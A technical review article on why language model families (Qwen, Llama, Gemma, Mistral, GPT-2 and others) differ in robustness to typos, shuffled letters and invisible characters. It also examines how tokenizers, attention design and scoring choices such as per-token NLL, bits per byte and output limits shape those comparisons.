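# Attributing differences in robustness between language model families to architectural components

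## What model families differ in, and what it means to explain their robustness

Much of the text that people give large language models is messy. Messages contain typos, scanned pages contain misread letters, and some users garble words on purpose to get past a filter. Here, a model is robust to the extent that it still does its job on such text. *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023), an early test of the extreme case, checked whether models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 could restore heavily scrambled passages and answer questions from them. GPT-4 did so almost perfectly.

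Language models can differ widely in how well they handle corrupted text. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) shuffled the letters inside words in a standard set of grade-school maths problems and tested models from several developers. On the clean problems, Qwen3-32B solved 95.8% and Llama-3.1-70B, which has more than twice as many parameters, solved 93.6%. With every word shuffled, accuracy fell by about 34 points to 62.2% for Qwen and by about 58 points to 35.8% for Llama.

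The two models have different tokenizers, sizes, training texts and internal designs, and any of these could explain the difference in robustness. The explanation also has to fit a second result from the same experiments. When Zhuo and colleagues introduced typos at a rate of 30% instead of shuffling letters, Llama-3.1-70B scored 62.5% and Qwen3-32B 62.0%, while a sibling model, Qwen3-30B, scored only 48.2%. Qwen models therefore don't cope better with bad spelling in general.

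A model family is a group of models that one developer releases under one name, with mostly the same design, tokenizer and training recipe. A checkpoint is one set of trained weights, such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Researchers measure only checkpoints, so a statement about a family is a generalisation from them.

### From letters to a prediction

All the families discussed here are decoder-only language models. Given some text, such a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, or piece of text. A tokenizer, which the developer fixes before training, splits text into tokens using a list called the vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rare string is split into several. Corrupting text changes how it is split. In an example from Zhuo and colleagues, inserting an invisible character after each letter of "the" turns one token into six.

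The model then looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), for example, describes a model built to run on a user's own device. That model has a vocabulary of 202,048 tokens and stores 6,656 numbers for each, so its lookup table alone has about 1.34 billion parameters.

In Muse Glimmer, these vectors pass through a stack of 52 layers. Each layer has an attention block, which lets every position take in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward block (also called an MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. The feed-forward block expands the vector from 6,656 numbers to 19,968 and then shrinks it back. Each block adds its output to its input. After the last layer, the model scores the final vector against every entry in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. It then picks a token, appends it to the text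 and repeats the process.

An attention block contains several heads that work side by side. For every position a head computes a query, a key and a value, which are shorter vectors (128 numbers each in Muse Glimmer). The share that position *i* takes from position *j* is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

where *q* is the query, *k* the key and *d* their length. The head's output at *i* is the sum of the values at all readable positions, each multiplied by its share. The sum stops at *i* because a decoder-only model cannot look ahead.

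Attention probably matters for reading scrambled words. If a scrambled word is split into five fragments, feed-forward blocks can't combine them until attention has brought their information to the same position, because these blocks process each position separately. But every family has attention, so its importance doesn't by itself explain why one family reads scrambled words better than another.

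### Two things called an "attention pattern"

People use "attention pattern" both for something the developer chooses and for something the model learns, and the two meanings are easy to confuse.

Attention design refers to the aspects of attention that the architecture fixes before training, including which positions a head can read. In sliding-window attention, a token reads only a fixed number of preceding tokens. Muse Glimmer uses a window of 2,048 tokens in three out of four layers, and the remaining layers read all preceding tokens. The model in *ZGCM-1* (2026) uses a window of only 128 tokens in 27 of its 32 layers.

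Developers also choose how heads share parameters. In grouped-query attention, several heads share the same keys and values, which saves memory. Muse Glimmer, for example, has 32 query heads in each layer but only 2 sets of keys and values. Finally, developers choose how to encode position, because the formula above contains nothing about word order apart from the rule against looking ahead. The common method is rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by angles that grow with position, so that their product depends on the distance between the two tokens. A setting called the base controls how slowly the angles grow, and developers raise it for models meant to read long texts.

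Attention weights, the numbers α in the formula, depend on both the learned parameters and the input text, so they change with every input. They can also vary widely under a single design. The smallest version of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, has 144 heads, all built alike. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored each head for how much weight it puts on the token just before (the previous-token score) and on whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the same sequence (the induction score). They then shuffled a stretch covering about 30% of the tokens and measured whether each head's attention spread out or narrowed. Heads with high induction scores tended to spread their attention (a correlation of 0.61 between score and spreading), and heads with high previous-token scores tended to narrow it (−0.67). These correlations don't show that either kind of head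 causes anything, but they do show that heads of identical design can react in opposite ways.

A model's design can limit its attention weights. A 128-token window forces the weight on anything further back to zero. But a 4,096-token window excludes nothing in a 300-character maths problem, which makes roughly 300 tokens even if the tokenizer splits it into single letters. So on that problem, a model with the larger window and a model without a window may attend to exactly the same positions.

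If someone finds attention heads in a robust model that pick out the right letters, that is a finding about the model's weights. It is also a finding about design only if a different design, trained the same way, would have failed to learn such heads. Zhuo and colleagues plotted attention on text full of invisible characters and found that some heads attend mostly to the real letters, which is an observation about weights. They also credit rotary encoding for the tolerance of shuffled letters, arguing that it keeps neighbouring characters close together. This is a hypothesis about design, and they leave the link between such behaviour and position encoding as an open problem.

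### Components of the checkpoints

The table covers the checkpoints that most of the evidence comes from. Byte-pair encoding (BPE) builds a vocabulary by merging character sequences that often occur together, and byte fallback means that the tokenizer splits any character missing from its vocabulary into raw bytes. SentencePiece is a software library for building tokenizers. A base model has only been trained to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has also been trained to answer requests. A dash means the entry is open, not that the model lacks the component.

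| Checkpoint | Tokenizer and vocabulary size | Splits digits | Sliding window | Grouped-query attention | Position encoding | Base or tuned | Training data disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 128,256 | – | – | – | rotary | tuned | – |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | byte-fallback BPE, 32,000 | – | 4,096 tokens | yes, 32 query heads to 8 key-value heads | rotary, base 10,000 | base | – |
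| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 32,000 | – | none | yes, 32 to 8 | rotary, base 1,000,000 | tuned | – |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 32,768 | – | none | yes, as in v0.2 | rotary, as in v0.2 | tuned | nothing on the model card |
| Qwen2.5-7B | – | – | – | yes | rotary | tuned | – |
| Qwen3 | – | – | – | – | rotary | tuned, with an optional reasoning mode | – |
| Gemma-2-9B | SentencePiece, 256,128 | yes | 4,096 tokens, in every other layer | yes | rotary | base | kinds of text, no named sources |
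| Gemma 3 | about 256,000 | – | in five of every six layers | yes | rotary, base 10,000 (local) and 1,000,000 (global) | – | – |
| Phi-3.5-mini | – | – | – | – | – | tuned | – |
| GPT-2 | – | – | – | no | not rotary | base | – |

The figure for Llama comes from *TokEval* (2026), which checked it against the trained weights. The attention entries for Qwen2.5 and GPT-2 come from Chan and colleagues, who name grouped queries, rotary encoding and vocabulary size as possible explanations for the gap between those two families. The rotary entries for Llama-3 and Qwen3 follow from Zhuo and colleagues' explanation for the models they tested. These entries are less certain than the ones developers document themselves.

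The Mistral rows show that the design can change from one version of a model to the next, even when the family name stays the same. Version 0.1 has sliding-window attention. Mistral AI's model card for version 0.2, *mistralai-Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0-2*, lists "No Sliding-Window Attention" among the changes. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.3* describes version 0.3 as version 0.2 with a larger vocabulary, so it has no sliding window either. This is easy to get wrong, partly because the version 0.2 card also lists the features of version 0.1, including the window. *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts* (2025) attributes sliding-window attention to Mistral 7B and all its instruction-tuned variants, which is correct only for version 0.1.

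Configuration files can also be wrong. In *Sliding window should be null in config.json*, DrNicefellow, a user of a community copy of Mistral version 0.2, asked for a correction to the window setting, and the maintainers made it the next day. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (Labiosa, Buff and colleagues, 2026), one of the main studies of how damage moves through the layers, used version 0.3, so a sliding window does not explain Mistral's behavior in its experiments.

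Google's Gemma family has changed its attention design with every generation. In *Gemma* (2024), the 7B model gives each of its 16 heads its own keys and values, while all 8 heads in the 2B model share one set. *Gemma 2* (2024) introduced grouped-query attention and alternated windowed layers with global ones. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) moved to five windowed layers for each global layer. The models in *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) keep roughly that ratio but use only partial rotary encoding in the global layers, where most of them also reuse the keys as values. The shared name is therefore little reason to expect a result on Gemma-2-9B to hold for Gemma 4.

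Gemma's tokenizer seems to have changed less, at least early on. It came from Gemini, Google's larger family, and Gemma 2 kept the Gemini vocabulary. The tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so "48" always enters the model as "4" and "8".

The models also differ in tuning. Labiosa and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9B as a base model and the other four models in their main comparison as instruction-tuned ones. The column on training data is nearly empty. According to *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025), Google describes the data for Gemma 2 as web documents, code and science articles without naming the sources. The exact window length is public, but Google's description of the data doesn't show how many misspelled pages the model saw in training, which could easily matter more.

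### What would count as an explanation

Someone who says that attention explains why Qwen3-32B beats Llama-3.1-70B on scrambled maths problems could mean several things, and they call for different evidence.

The weakest claim is that a component predicts robustness across models, so that knowing a model has it helps you guess how robust the model is. A survey of enough models can support this. But if the developers who favour some attention design also train on more text, the design will predict robustness without contributing to it. Such confounding is harder to rule out in a small survey. Labiosa and colleagues compared internal states on clean and corrupted text in five models and found that the difference shrinks with depth in Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B but mostly grows in Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They note that this split follows model family, but with five models from five families,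 it may equally follow other differences between the models.

A stronger claim is that the component causes the difference between two particular models. If so, retraining Llama-3.1-70B with Qwen's version of the component and everything else unchanged should shrink the 26-point gap. Zhuo and colleagues may well be right that rotary encoding helps models read shuffled words. But Llama and Qwen both have it, so its presence alone can't explain why one does better, though its settings could still differ. Chan and colleagues write that the differences they measured between GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 do not establish an architectural cause, and that nobody has yet tested whether grouped queries, rotary encoding or vocabulary size explain them.

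The strongest claim is that altering the component in a given model would change how robust that model is. Engineers would want to know this, and testing it requires intervening on the component itself. Activation patching, a related experiment, can show that an internal state matters, but not that changing the component that produces it would help. The researcher copies internal states from a run on clean text into a run on corrupted text and checks whether the correct answer returns. When Labiosa and colleagues did this on Llama-3-8B, restoring a single early layer, up to about the eighth, recovered lost answers most reliably. But when they trained small add-on modules, called adapters, to repair the damage by adjusting the attention parameters, those placed in layers 5 to 9 lowered accuracy on corrupted problems by 6.4 percentage points.

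A component can also affect robustness in two models without explaining any of the gap between them. This would be true of rotary encoding if removing it ruined Llama-3.1-70B's reading of scrambled words and did just as much harm to Qwen3-32B's.

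## How robustness to corrupted text is measured and compared

The size of the gap these claims describe between models depends on how researchers run the test. They pick a set of texts, usually a standard benchmark, and corrupt each one by a fixed rule at a stated rate. Then they run each model on the clean and corrupted versions with the same settings and score both, using the score on the clean text as the clean baseline. Some researchers corrupt only the problem and leave the instructions intact, so that a model doesn't fail because it misread the instructions. Zhao, Liu and colleagues did this in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025).

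### Ways to corrupt a text

The table shows what the common perturbations might do to the word "doctor".

| Perturbation | Rule | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard typo | hit a neighbouring key, or add, drop or swap a letter | docror |
| Random character substitution | replace a character with any letter, digit or punctuation mark | do7tor |
| Letter shuffling | rearrange the letters inside the word | dtocor |
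| Invisible characters | insert a non-printing character after each letter | doctor (looks unchanged) |
| Case change | switch between capitals and small letters | dOctoR |
| OCR noise | replace characters with ones that look similar | d0ctor |

Researchers use the same names for different ways of corrupting text. For keyboard typos, Chan and colleagues only replace characters with their neighbours on the keyboard. Zhao and colleagues use all four kinds of slip. Their program imitates a human typist by putting more typos in longer words and in the later letters of a word, and by swapping two letters only if a typist would use different hands for them. It leaves numbers unchanged so that a maths problem keeps its answer. Participants judged 10 out of 15 English sentences with these typos to be natural, compared with about 5 out of 15 when the same slips were made without regard to the keyboard.

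Whether typos are realistic has a large effect on scores. At a typo rate of 70%, a small Gemma 3 model solved 38.8% of grade-school maths problems with realistic typos and 12.0% with unrealistic ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models' training data may have included realistic typos.

Studies also change case in different ways. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (Moradi and Samwald, 2021) switches the case of either a word's first letter or all its letters, while Labiosa and colleagues apply case swaps to 10% of characters. OCR noise imitates the mistakes that optical character recognition software makes when reading scanned pages. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) uses common confusions such as "m" for "rn".

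Zhuo and colleagues test the effect of invisible characters by inserting one, two or three after every visible character, drawn from 256 non-printing characters called variation selectors. Qwen3-30B solved 95.6% of the maths problems when the text was clean, 57.5% with one invisible character inserted after each visible one, 7.0% with two and 2.2% with three.

Other perturbations work on larger units. Chan and colleagues replace tokens with random ones from the model's vocabulary, replace words with random words or synonyms, and shuffle the tokens within a stretch of text. Shuffling tokens changes their order but leaves most words readable, so it tests something different from shuffling letters.

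The perturbation rate also needs a unit. Zhao and colleagues use a rate of 10% to mean one typo for every ten words. If each character instead has a 10% chance of corruption, a five-letter word stays intact with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the noise damages about four in ten such words.

Comparing perturbations at different rates can mislead as well. Labiosa and colleagues found at first that one training method worked better against typos and OCR noise, and another against changes in case and spacing. They had used different rates for different perturbations, and when they set every rate to 10%, the pattern disappeared. (These experiments also had a scoring fault, which comes up below.)

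### One word, two tokenizers

A model receives corrupted text as tokens made by its tokenizer, not as individual letters. *TokSuite* (2025), a study of models with different tokenizers, gives the example of the misspelling "doctro". Suppose that tokenizer A has the whole word "doctor" in its vocabulary, while tokenizer B builds it from two pieces. The splits below are illustrative and don't come from real models.

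| | doctor | doctro |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer A | doctor | doct + ro |
| Tokenizer B | doc + tor | doc + t + ro |

With tokenizer A, the typo replaces the model's one familiar token with two others, while tokenizer B still produces "doc". The same typo therefore changes the two models' inputs differently before any attention is computed. *TokSuite* reports that tokenizers that keep words whole tend to be more vulnerable to such errors.

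More noise doesn't always do more damage, because inserted characters can change how the text is tokenized. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted a visible "A" after every character, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell to 3.2%, much lower than when they inserted two. They found that the tokenizer often merged a single "A" with the letters next to it, hiding the original letters inside new tokens. When they forced the tokenizer to treat every character separately, one "A" no longer did more damage than two.

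### Scoring answers

If a benchmark has right answers, the simplest measure of robustness is the drop in accuracy. Researchers report it either in percentage points or as a share of the clean score:

$$D_{\text{abs}} = A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{corrupted}}, \qquad D_{\text{rel}} = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{corrupted}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

Absolute and relative drops in score can rank two models in opposite orders. Zhao and colleagues averaged scores across tasks for each language and model family. In Arabic, typos at a rate of 10% lowered the Qwen average from 47.2 to 44.6 and the average for OLMo, a family from the Allen Institute for AI, from 30.6 to 28.5. OLMo seems more robust in absolute terms, since it lost 2.1 points and Qwen lost 2.6. But Qwen does better in relative terms, since it lost 5.5% of its clean score and OLMo lost 6.9%.

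The choice of measure matters most when the clean scores are far apart, as they are here. It doesn't change the ranking of Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B on maths problems with shuffled letters, because their clean scores are close and Llama loses far more on both measures (62% of its clean score, against 35% for Qwen).

Multiple-choice tests have another problem because a model can score 25% on four-option questions by guessing. If corruption lowers one model's score from 85% to 30% and another's from 45% to 28%, the relative drops are 65% and 38%, so the second model looks much more robust. But if you count only the part of each score above 25%, the drops are 92% and 85%. Both models now score close to chance, so the test provides little basis for distinguishing them.

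This happened with the small Gemma model. At a 10% typo rate, it scored 43.4% on a multiple-choice test with realistic typos and 35.7% with unrealistic ones. At a 70% rate, the scores were 31.3% and 30.6%, so the gap had almost vanished. On the maths problems, where guessing rarely works, the gap grew from 7 points to 27. A researcher with only the multiple-choice scores might conclude that realism stops mattering at high typo rates.

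Accuracy can also stay level while individual answers change. The answer-flip rate counts those changes:

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i \neq \tilde{a}_i]$$

Here *a* is the answer to the clean version of question *i*, *ã* is the answer to the corrupted version, and the bracket equals 1 if they differ. If 12 of 100 answers go from right to wrong and 10 go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only 2 points, but the flip rate is at least 22%. If the model samples its words at random, some answers will flip even when the text stays the same, so a fair test also runs the clean text twice.

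Some researchers count how many answers become wrong only among the questions that a model first got right. Labiosa and colleagues did this with three kinds of typing error and found that 87–90% of Llama-3-8B's correct answers stayed correct, compared with 60–72% of Phi-3.5's. However, each model had its own set of 200 questions. Llama-3-8B solves fewer clean problems than Phi-3.5 (78.4% against 85.4%), so its set may contain easier questions, which could also be easier to solve with typos.

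### Scoring predictions and wording

Ordinary text has no right answers, so researchers often measure how well the model predicts it. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average penalty that a model pays for the probability it gave each actual next token:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens, and the probability of each token depends on those before it. A model that gives every actual token a probability of 1 scores 0, and higher scores are worse. When researchers compute NLL on the corrupted text itself, the score also penalizes failure to predict the corruption. Nobody could guess that the next word would be "do7tor", so a rise in NLL doesn't necessarily mean that the model has failed to interpret the text.

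Output divergence compares what the model writes after the clean and the corrupted text. Chan and colleagues define it as

$$\text{Output divergence} = \frac{\text{EditDistance}(y, \hat{y})}{\max(|y|, |\hat{y}|)}$$

where the edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one output into the other. The result runs from 0 for identical outputs to 1 for completely different ones. It takes no account of whether the output is right. If "She has 18 eggs" becomes "She has 81 eggs", two of 15 characters change, for a divergence of 0.13, although the answer is now wrong. If it becomes "Eighteen", the divergence is high and the answer is still right.

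Tao and colleagues instead compare the probabilities a model gives to every possible next token. Their main measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and log 2 if they don't overlap. They also report how often the most likely next token stays the same, which is one minus a flip rate.

### GPT-2 and Qwen2.5

Chan and colleagues used NLL and output divergence to compare four GPT-2 checkpoints with two Qwen2.5 checkpoints, which have 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They tested the models on 300 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and applied six perturbations at rates of 5%, 30% and 50%.

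With 5% of tokens replaced at random, the average NLL was 0.438 higher for GPT-2 than for Qwen2.5. It would be natural to conclude that Qwen2.5 handles the corruption better. But on clean text, GPT-2's NLL was already 0.592 higher. To find out which family got worse by more, you have to subtract each family's clean score:

$$D(p) = [\text{NLL}_{\text{GPT}}(p) - \text{NLL}_{\text{GPT}}(0)] - [\text{NLL}_{\text{Qwen}}(p) - \text{NLL}_{\text{Qwen}}(0)]$$

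The difference in how much the two models deteriorate equals the gap between them on corrupted text minus the gap on clean text, or 0.438 − 0.592 = −0.154. GPT-2 predicts the corrupted text less well than Qwen2.5 does, but corruption worsens its predictions less.

The next table gives the results for all six perturbations. Positive numbers mean the corruption affected GPT-2 more, and negative numbers mean it affected Qwen2.5 more.

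| Perturbation | NLL rise, 5% | 30% | 50% | Output divergence, 5% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character substitution | 0.052 | −0.695 | −0.962 | 0.043 | 0.048 | 0.032 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.096 | −0.519 | −0.822 | 0.043 | 0.041 | 0.024 |
| Token substitution | −0.154 | −0.860 | −1.302 | 0.002 | 0.008 | −0.012 |
| Word substitution | −0.053 | −0.135 | −0.236 | −0.017 | 0.018 | 0.008 |
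| Synonyms | −0.020 | −0.042 | −0.070 | −0.033 | 0.010 | 0.023 |
| Token shuffling | 0.108 | 0.299 | 0.263 | 0.030 | 0.071 | 0.059 |

The two measures often differ on which family is more affected. With 30% of characters replaced, Qwen2.5 does worse by NLL, while GPT-2 does slightly worse by output divergence. The measures match at every rate only for token shuffling, which affects GPT-2 more. Chan and colleagues conclude that their results don't support a single ranking of the two families, and they give no margin of error for the adjusted NLL figures.

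The family averages also depend on which checkpoints are in them. In a separate run with 5% of tokens replaced, NLL ranged from 4.81 for the smallest GPT-2 to 4.29 for the largest, and was 4.22 for the smaller Qwen2.5. An average over four GPT-2 sizes hides how close the largest GPT-2 is to the smaller Qwen2.5.

### Why NLL per token misleads across tokenizers

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting the clean baseline leaves a deeper problem. NLL is averaged per token, and the amount of text in a token depends on the tokenizer. A tokenizer that cuts a sentence into fewer, longer pieces gives its model fewer but harder predictions to make.

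Vocabulary size also affects NLL comparisons. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) illustrates this with untrained models that give every token the same probability. Such a model has an NLL of log *V*, where *V* is its vocabulary size. This is 10.4 for Mistral-7B v0.1, which has 32,000 tokens, and 12.5 for Gemma-2-9B, which has 256,128. An untrained Mistral would therefore appear to beat an untrained Gemma by 2.1.

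This probably distorts the token-substitution results above. If the substitutes are drawn at random from a vocabulary of size *V*, no model can average a penalty below log *V* on them. Qwen2.5's vocabulary is about three times the size of GPT-2's, which raises this minimum by log 3, or about 1.1, per random token. With half the tokens replaced, the average over all tokens rises by about 0.55, roughly 40% of the reported difference of 1.302. This estimate is rough because it compares minimum penalties rather than actual ones, but it suggests that a good part of Qwen2.5's apparent fragility arises because random tokens are harder to predict when they come from a larger vocabulary.

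Per-token NLL can mislead even within a single model. For the smallest GPT-2, Chan and colleagues report an NLL of 3.917 on clean text, 7.213 with 30% of characters replaced, and 6.732 with 50% replaced. The drop in NLL between 30% and 50% replacement is unlikely to mean that the model copes better with more damaged text, because its output divergence rises over the same range, from 0.883 to 0.932.

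Chan and colleagues don't explain the fall, but retokenization is probably the cause. As more characters change, less of the text matches the tokenizer's longer tokens, so the tokenizer splits it into shorter ones, many of them single characters. There are only about 70 letters, digits and common punctuation marks, and guessing evenly among 70 options gives an NLL of log 70, or 4.2. The model thus makes more predictions, and many of them are easier. If the text at 50% has over 7% more tokens than the text at 30%, its total NLL is higher even though its average per token is lower. Replacing whole tokens doesn't split the text into smaller pieces, and the NLL then keeps rising, from 8.569 to 10.238.

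### Bits per byte

The usual remedy is to divide the total penalty by the length of the text in bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. (An ordinary English letter takes one byte.) *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{\text{number of bytes}} \times \frac{\text{NLL}}{\ln 2}$$

Dividing by ln 2 turns natural logarithms into bits. Suppose that a sentence is 40 bytes long. Model A cuts it into 10 tokens with an average NLL of 3.0 per token, and model B cuts it into 8 tokens with an average of 3.6. B predicts the sentence slightly better despite its higher NLL per token, because its total NLL is 28.8 and A's is 30. Those totals work out to 1.04 bits per byte for B and 1.08 for A.

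Some perturbations change the number of bytes in a text. A variation selector takes three or four bytes, so inserting one after each letter of "the" turns 3 bytes into at least 12. Dividing the total loss by the longer length would make the corrupted text look easier to predict than it was, so dividing by the original length is safer.

*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes bits per byte as independent of the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo dispute this using untrained models. On English web text, these models score best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens, even though none of them has learned anything. On one multiple-choice benchmark, an untrained model's score ranged from 4.34 to 10.00 bits per byte depending on its vocabulary, while its accuracy stayed at 23%.

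The same argument applies to a rise in bits per byte under corruption. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has a loss of 15.6 bits per token. If corruption increases the number of tokens per 100 bytes from 25 to 40, the model's score rises from 3.9 to 6.2 bits per byte. With a tokenizer whose token count increased less, the rise would be smaller, even though the model had still learned nothing.

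Bits per byte may also be a poor guide to how well trained models perform on tasks. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined 85 models that had the same layers and training documents but different tokenizers. The correlation between bits per byte and accuracy was −0.30 on grade-school maths, the strongest of four benchmarks, and close to zero on a test of grammar. Bits per byte is still a fairer basis than per-token NLL for comparing GPT-2 with Qwen2.5, but *Paloma* (2023) recommends giving all the models the same vocabulary where possible, which removes the problem.

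### When the scoring creates the effect

Accuracy avoids these difficulties with tokens, but it depends on a program that finds the answer in the model's output. Labiosa and colleagues trained an adapter to help Phi-3.5 with corrupted maths problems and compared its accuracy with and without the adapter. When their program stopped each response after 100 tokens, the adapter seemed to raise accuracy by 7.3 percentage points, but with a limit of 512 tokens it lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. Phi-3.5 was working through the problems step by step, and the shorter limit cut off many solutions before the final answer. The program scored these as empty, so anything that made the model write less looked like an improvement. Raising the limit also turned an adapter's apparent gain of 11.6 points on Qwen2.5-7B into a loss of 7.5.

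A short output limit could just as easily distort a comparison between families. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted one invisible character after each visible one, Qwen3-30B wrote out a cleaned-up version of the problem in 67.3% of its responses, while Llama-3.1-70B did so in only 5%. Rewriting the problem takes extra tokens, but Qwen solved about half the problems it rewrote and a third of the others. A short limit would penalise Qwen for this rewriting, which probably helps it.

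The program can also pick the wrong part of the output. *Adding Typos Made Haiku's Accuracy Go Up*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of Anthropic's Claude models on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. As the typo rate rose to 16%, Claude Opus's accuracy dropped by 9%, while the smaller Claude Haiku's rose by 22%. Two versions of Haiku showed this effect, but small models from the Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama families didn't.

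This looked like a real difference between families, and the experimenters tried to explain it. They first guessed that Haiku puts more effort into text that is harder to read, but its responses got shorter as typos increased. They then tried two other benchmarks, where typos lowered Haiku's accuracy, as one would expect.

The cause was the grading program. Haiku often wrote several blocks of code in one response, and the program ran only the last. With more typos, Haiku switched to writing a single block about 20% of the time, so the program missed fewer correct answers. When the experimenters scored every block, the improvement disappeared. Changing only the grading program could move Haiku's score from 31% to 53%, a difference almost as large as the gap between Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B on shuffled maths problems.

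## What family comparisons have found, and how far size and training account for it

Cut-off answers probably don't explain the gap between Qwen and Llama, because Zhuo and colleagues let each model they ran locally write up to 20,000 tokens per problem. They also always used the model's most likely next token, which removes most of the random variation between runs.

The table compares Llama-3.1-70B with Qwen3-30B on the grade-school maths problems. Qwen3 models have a "thinking" mode, in which they write a long chain of reasoning before answering. Llama-3.1 has no such mode, so the table gives Qwen's results with thinking switched off.

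| Corruption | Qwen3-30B | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 93.6% | 0.5 |
| One invisible character after each visible one | 43.4% | 10.0% | 33.4 |
| Two | 4.7% | 1.1% | 3.6 |
| Three | 2.6% | 1.1% | 1.5 |
| Typos in 30% of words | 48.2% | 62.5% | −14.3 |
| Letters shuffled in every word | 38.5% | 35.8% | 2.7 |

Qwen3-30B is far ahead with one invisible character, well behind with typos and roughly level with shuffled letters. (Its score for shuffled letters is the sum of the correct answers in a breakdown by type of response.) The typos are harsher than most human ones because Zhuo and colleagues replace letters using a list that mixes neighbouring keys with look-alikes, so "a" can become "s" or "@".

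The choice of Qwen model matters about as much as the choice of family. When every word was shuffled, Qwen3-32B beat Llama-3.1-70B by 26 points, but it also beat Qwen3-30B by 24.

Some figures in the paper's text can mislead because they are thinking-mode scores reported simply as Qwen3-30B's, such as the drop from 95.6% to 57.5% with one invisible character. Comparing that 57.5% with Llama's 10.0% would add 14 points to the gap and attribute an effect of thinking mode to the model family.

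The models also received different prompts. Qwen and DeepSeek, a family from another Chinese developer, got their instructions in Chinese, while Llama got a sentence-by-sentence English translation. The maths problems were in English for all of them. This difference between the families is unrelated to their architecture, and nobody knows how much it matters.

### Three families across sizes, tasks and languages

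Zhao and colleagues ran a broader comparison, called MulTypo, of 18 models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families. They tested three sizes from each family, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The five tasks were natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), reading comprehension, multiple-choice exam questions, grade-school maths and translation. Each prompt included three worked examples before the question.

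The next table shows the share of their clean score that each family's instruction-tuned models lost when 10% of words had typos, averaged over tasks and languages.

| Size | Gemma 3 | OLMo 2 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (1B, 1B and 1.7B parameters) | 9.9% | 9.5% | 5.7% |
| Medium (4B, 7B and 4B) | 5.7% | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Large (12B, 13B and 8B) | 3.7% | 4.3% | 5.7% |

Qwen is the most robust family among the small models and the least robust among the medium and large ones. The small models are weak evidence because some of their scores are close to chance. Guessing would score about 33% on the inference task, 25% on each of the two multiple-choice tasks and almost nothing on the others, for an average of about 17%. The small OLMo model scored 16.3 with typos, so its score could hardly have fallen further. The large Qwen model has only 8 billion parameters, while the others have 12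 and 13 billion. The cleanest comparison is between the two medium models with 4 billion parameters, where Gemma lost 5.7% and Qwen 8.2%.

The order also changes with the language:

| Language | Gemma | OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0% | 3.0% | 5.6% |
| German | 1.5% | 6.4% | 4.0% |
| French | 2.8% | 6.3% | 3.3% |
| Greek | −0.2% | 5.1% | 6.5% |
| Arabic | 9.7% | 6.9% | 5.5% |
| Russian | 11.9% | 15.8% | 4.7% |
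| Hindi | 9.4% | 8.6% | 10.0% |
| Bengali | 10.6% | 5.9% | 17.5% |

Gemma lost the least in English, German, French and Greek, Qwen in Arabic and Russian, and OLMo in Hindi and Bengali. OLMo may again have lost little in Bengali because it had little to lose, scoring only 20.3 on clean text. Negative numbers mean a family did better with typos. Typos are unlikely to help Gemma read English, so its gain of about one point gives a rough idea of the random error in these averages. Differences of 1% or 2% between families therefore don't mean much.

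The families' order of robustness doesn't seem to hold across tasks either. On maths, Qwen's average score fell from about 40% to about 27% at a typo rate of 70%, while Gemma's fell from about 48% to 33% at a typo rate of 40%. Both lost about a third of their score, but Gemma, the more robust family on English text overall, lost it at a lower typo rate. Zhao and colleagues show the family averages for typo rates above 10% mainly in charts, so small changes of order are hard to judge.

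The maths scores may also be biased against a family that writes longer solutions, because the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning but the program stopped each answer after 200 tokens.

Other comparisons don't show a stable ranking either. *LANTERN* (2026), which covers Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi models, reports that robustness depends on both the model and the dataset. Gemma-2-2B stayed close to its clean score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, even at a perturbation rate of 50%, but lost about 12% in one of the tests on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The stable MMLU-Pro score would be little evidence of robustness if the model was already close to chance, as a model this small may be on a hard exam.

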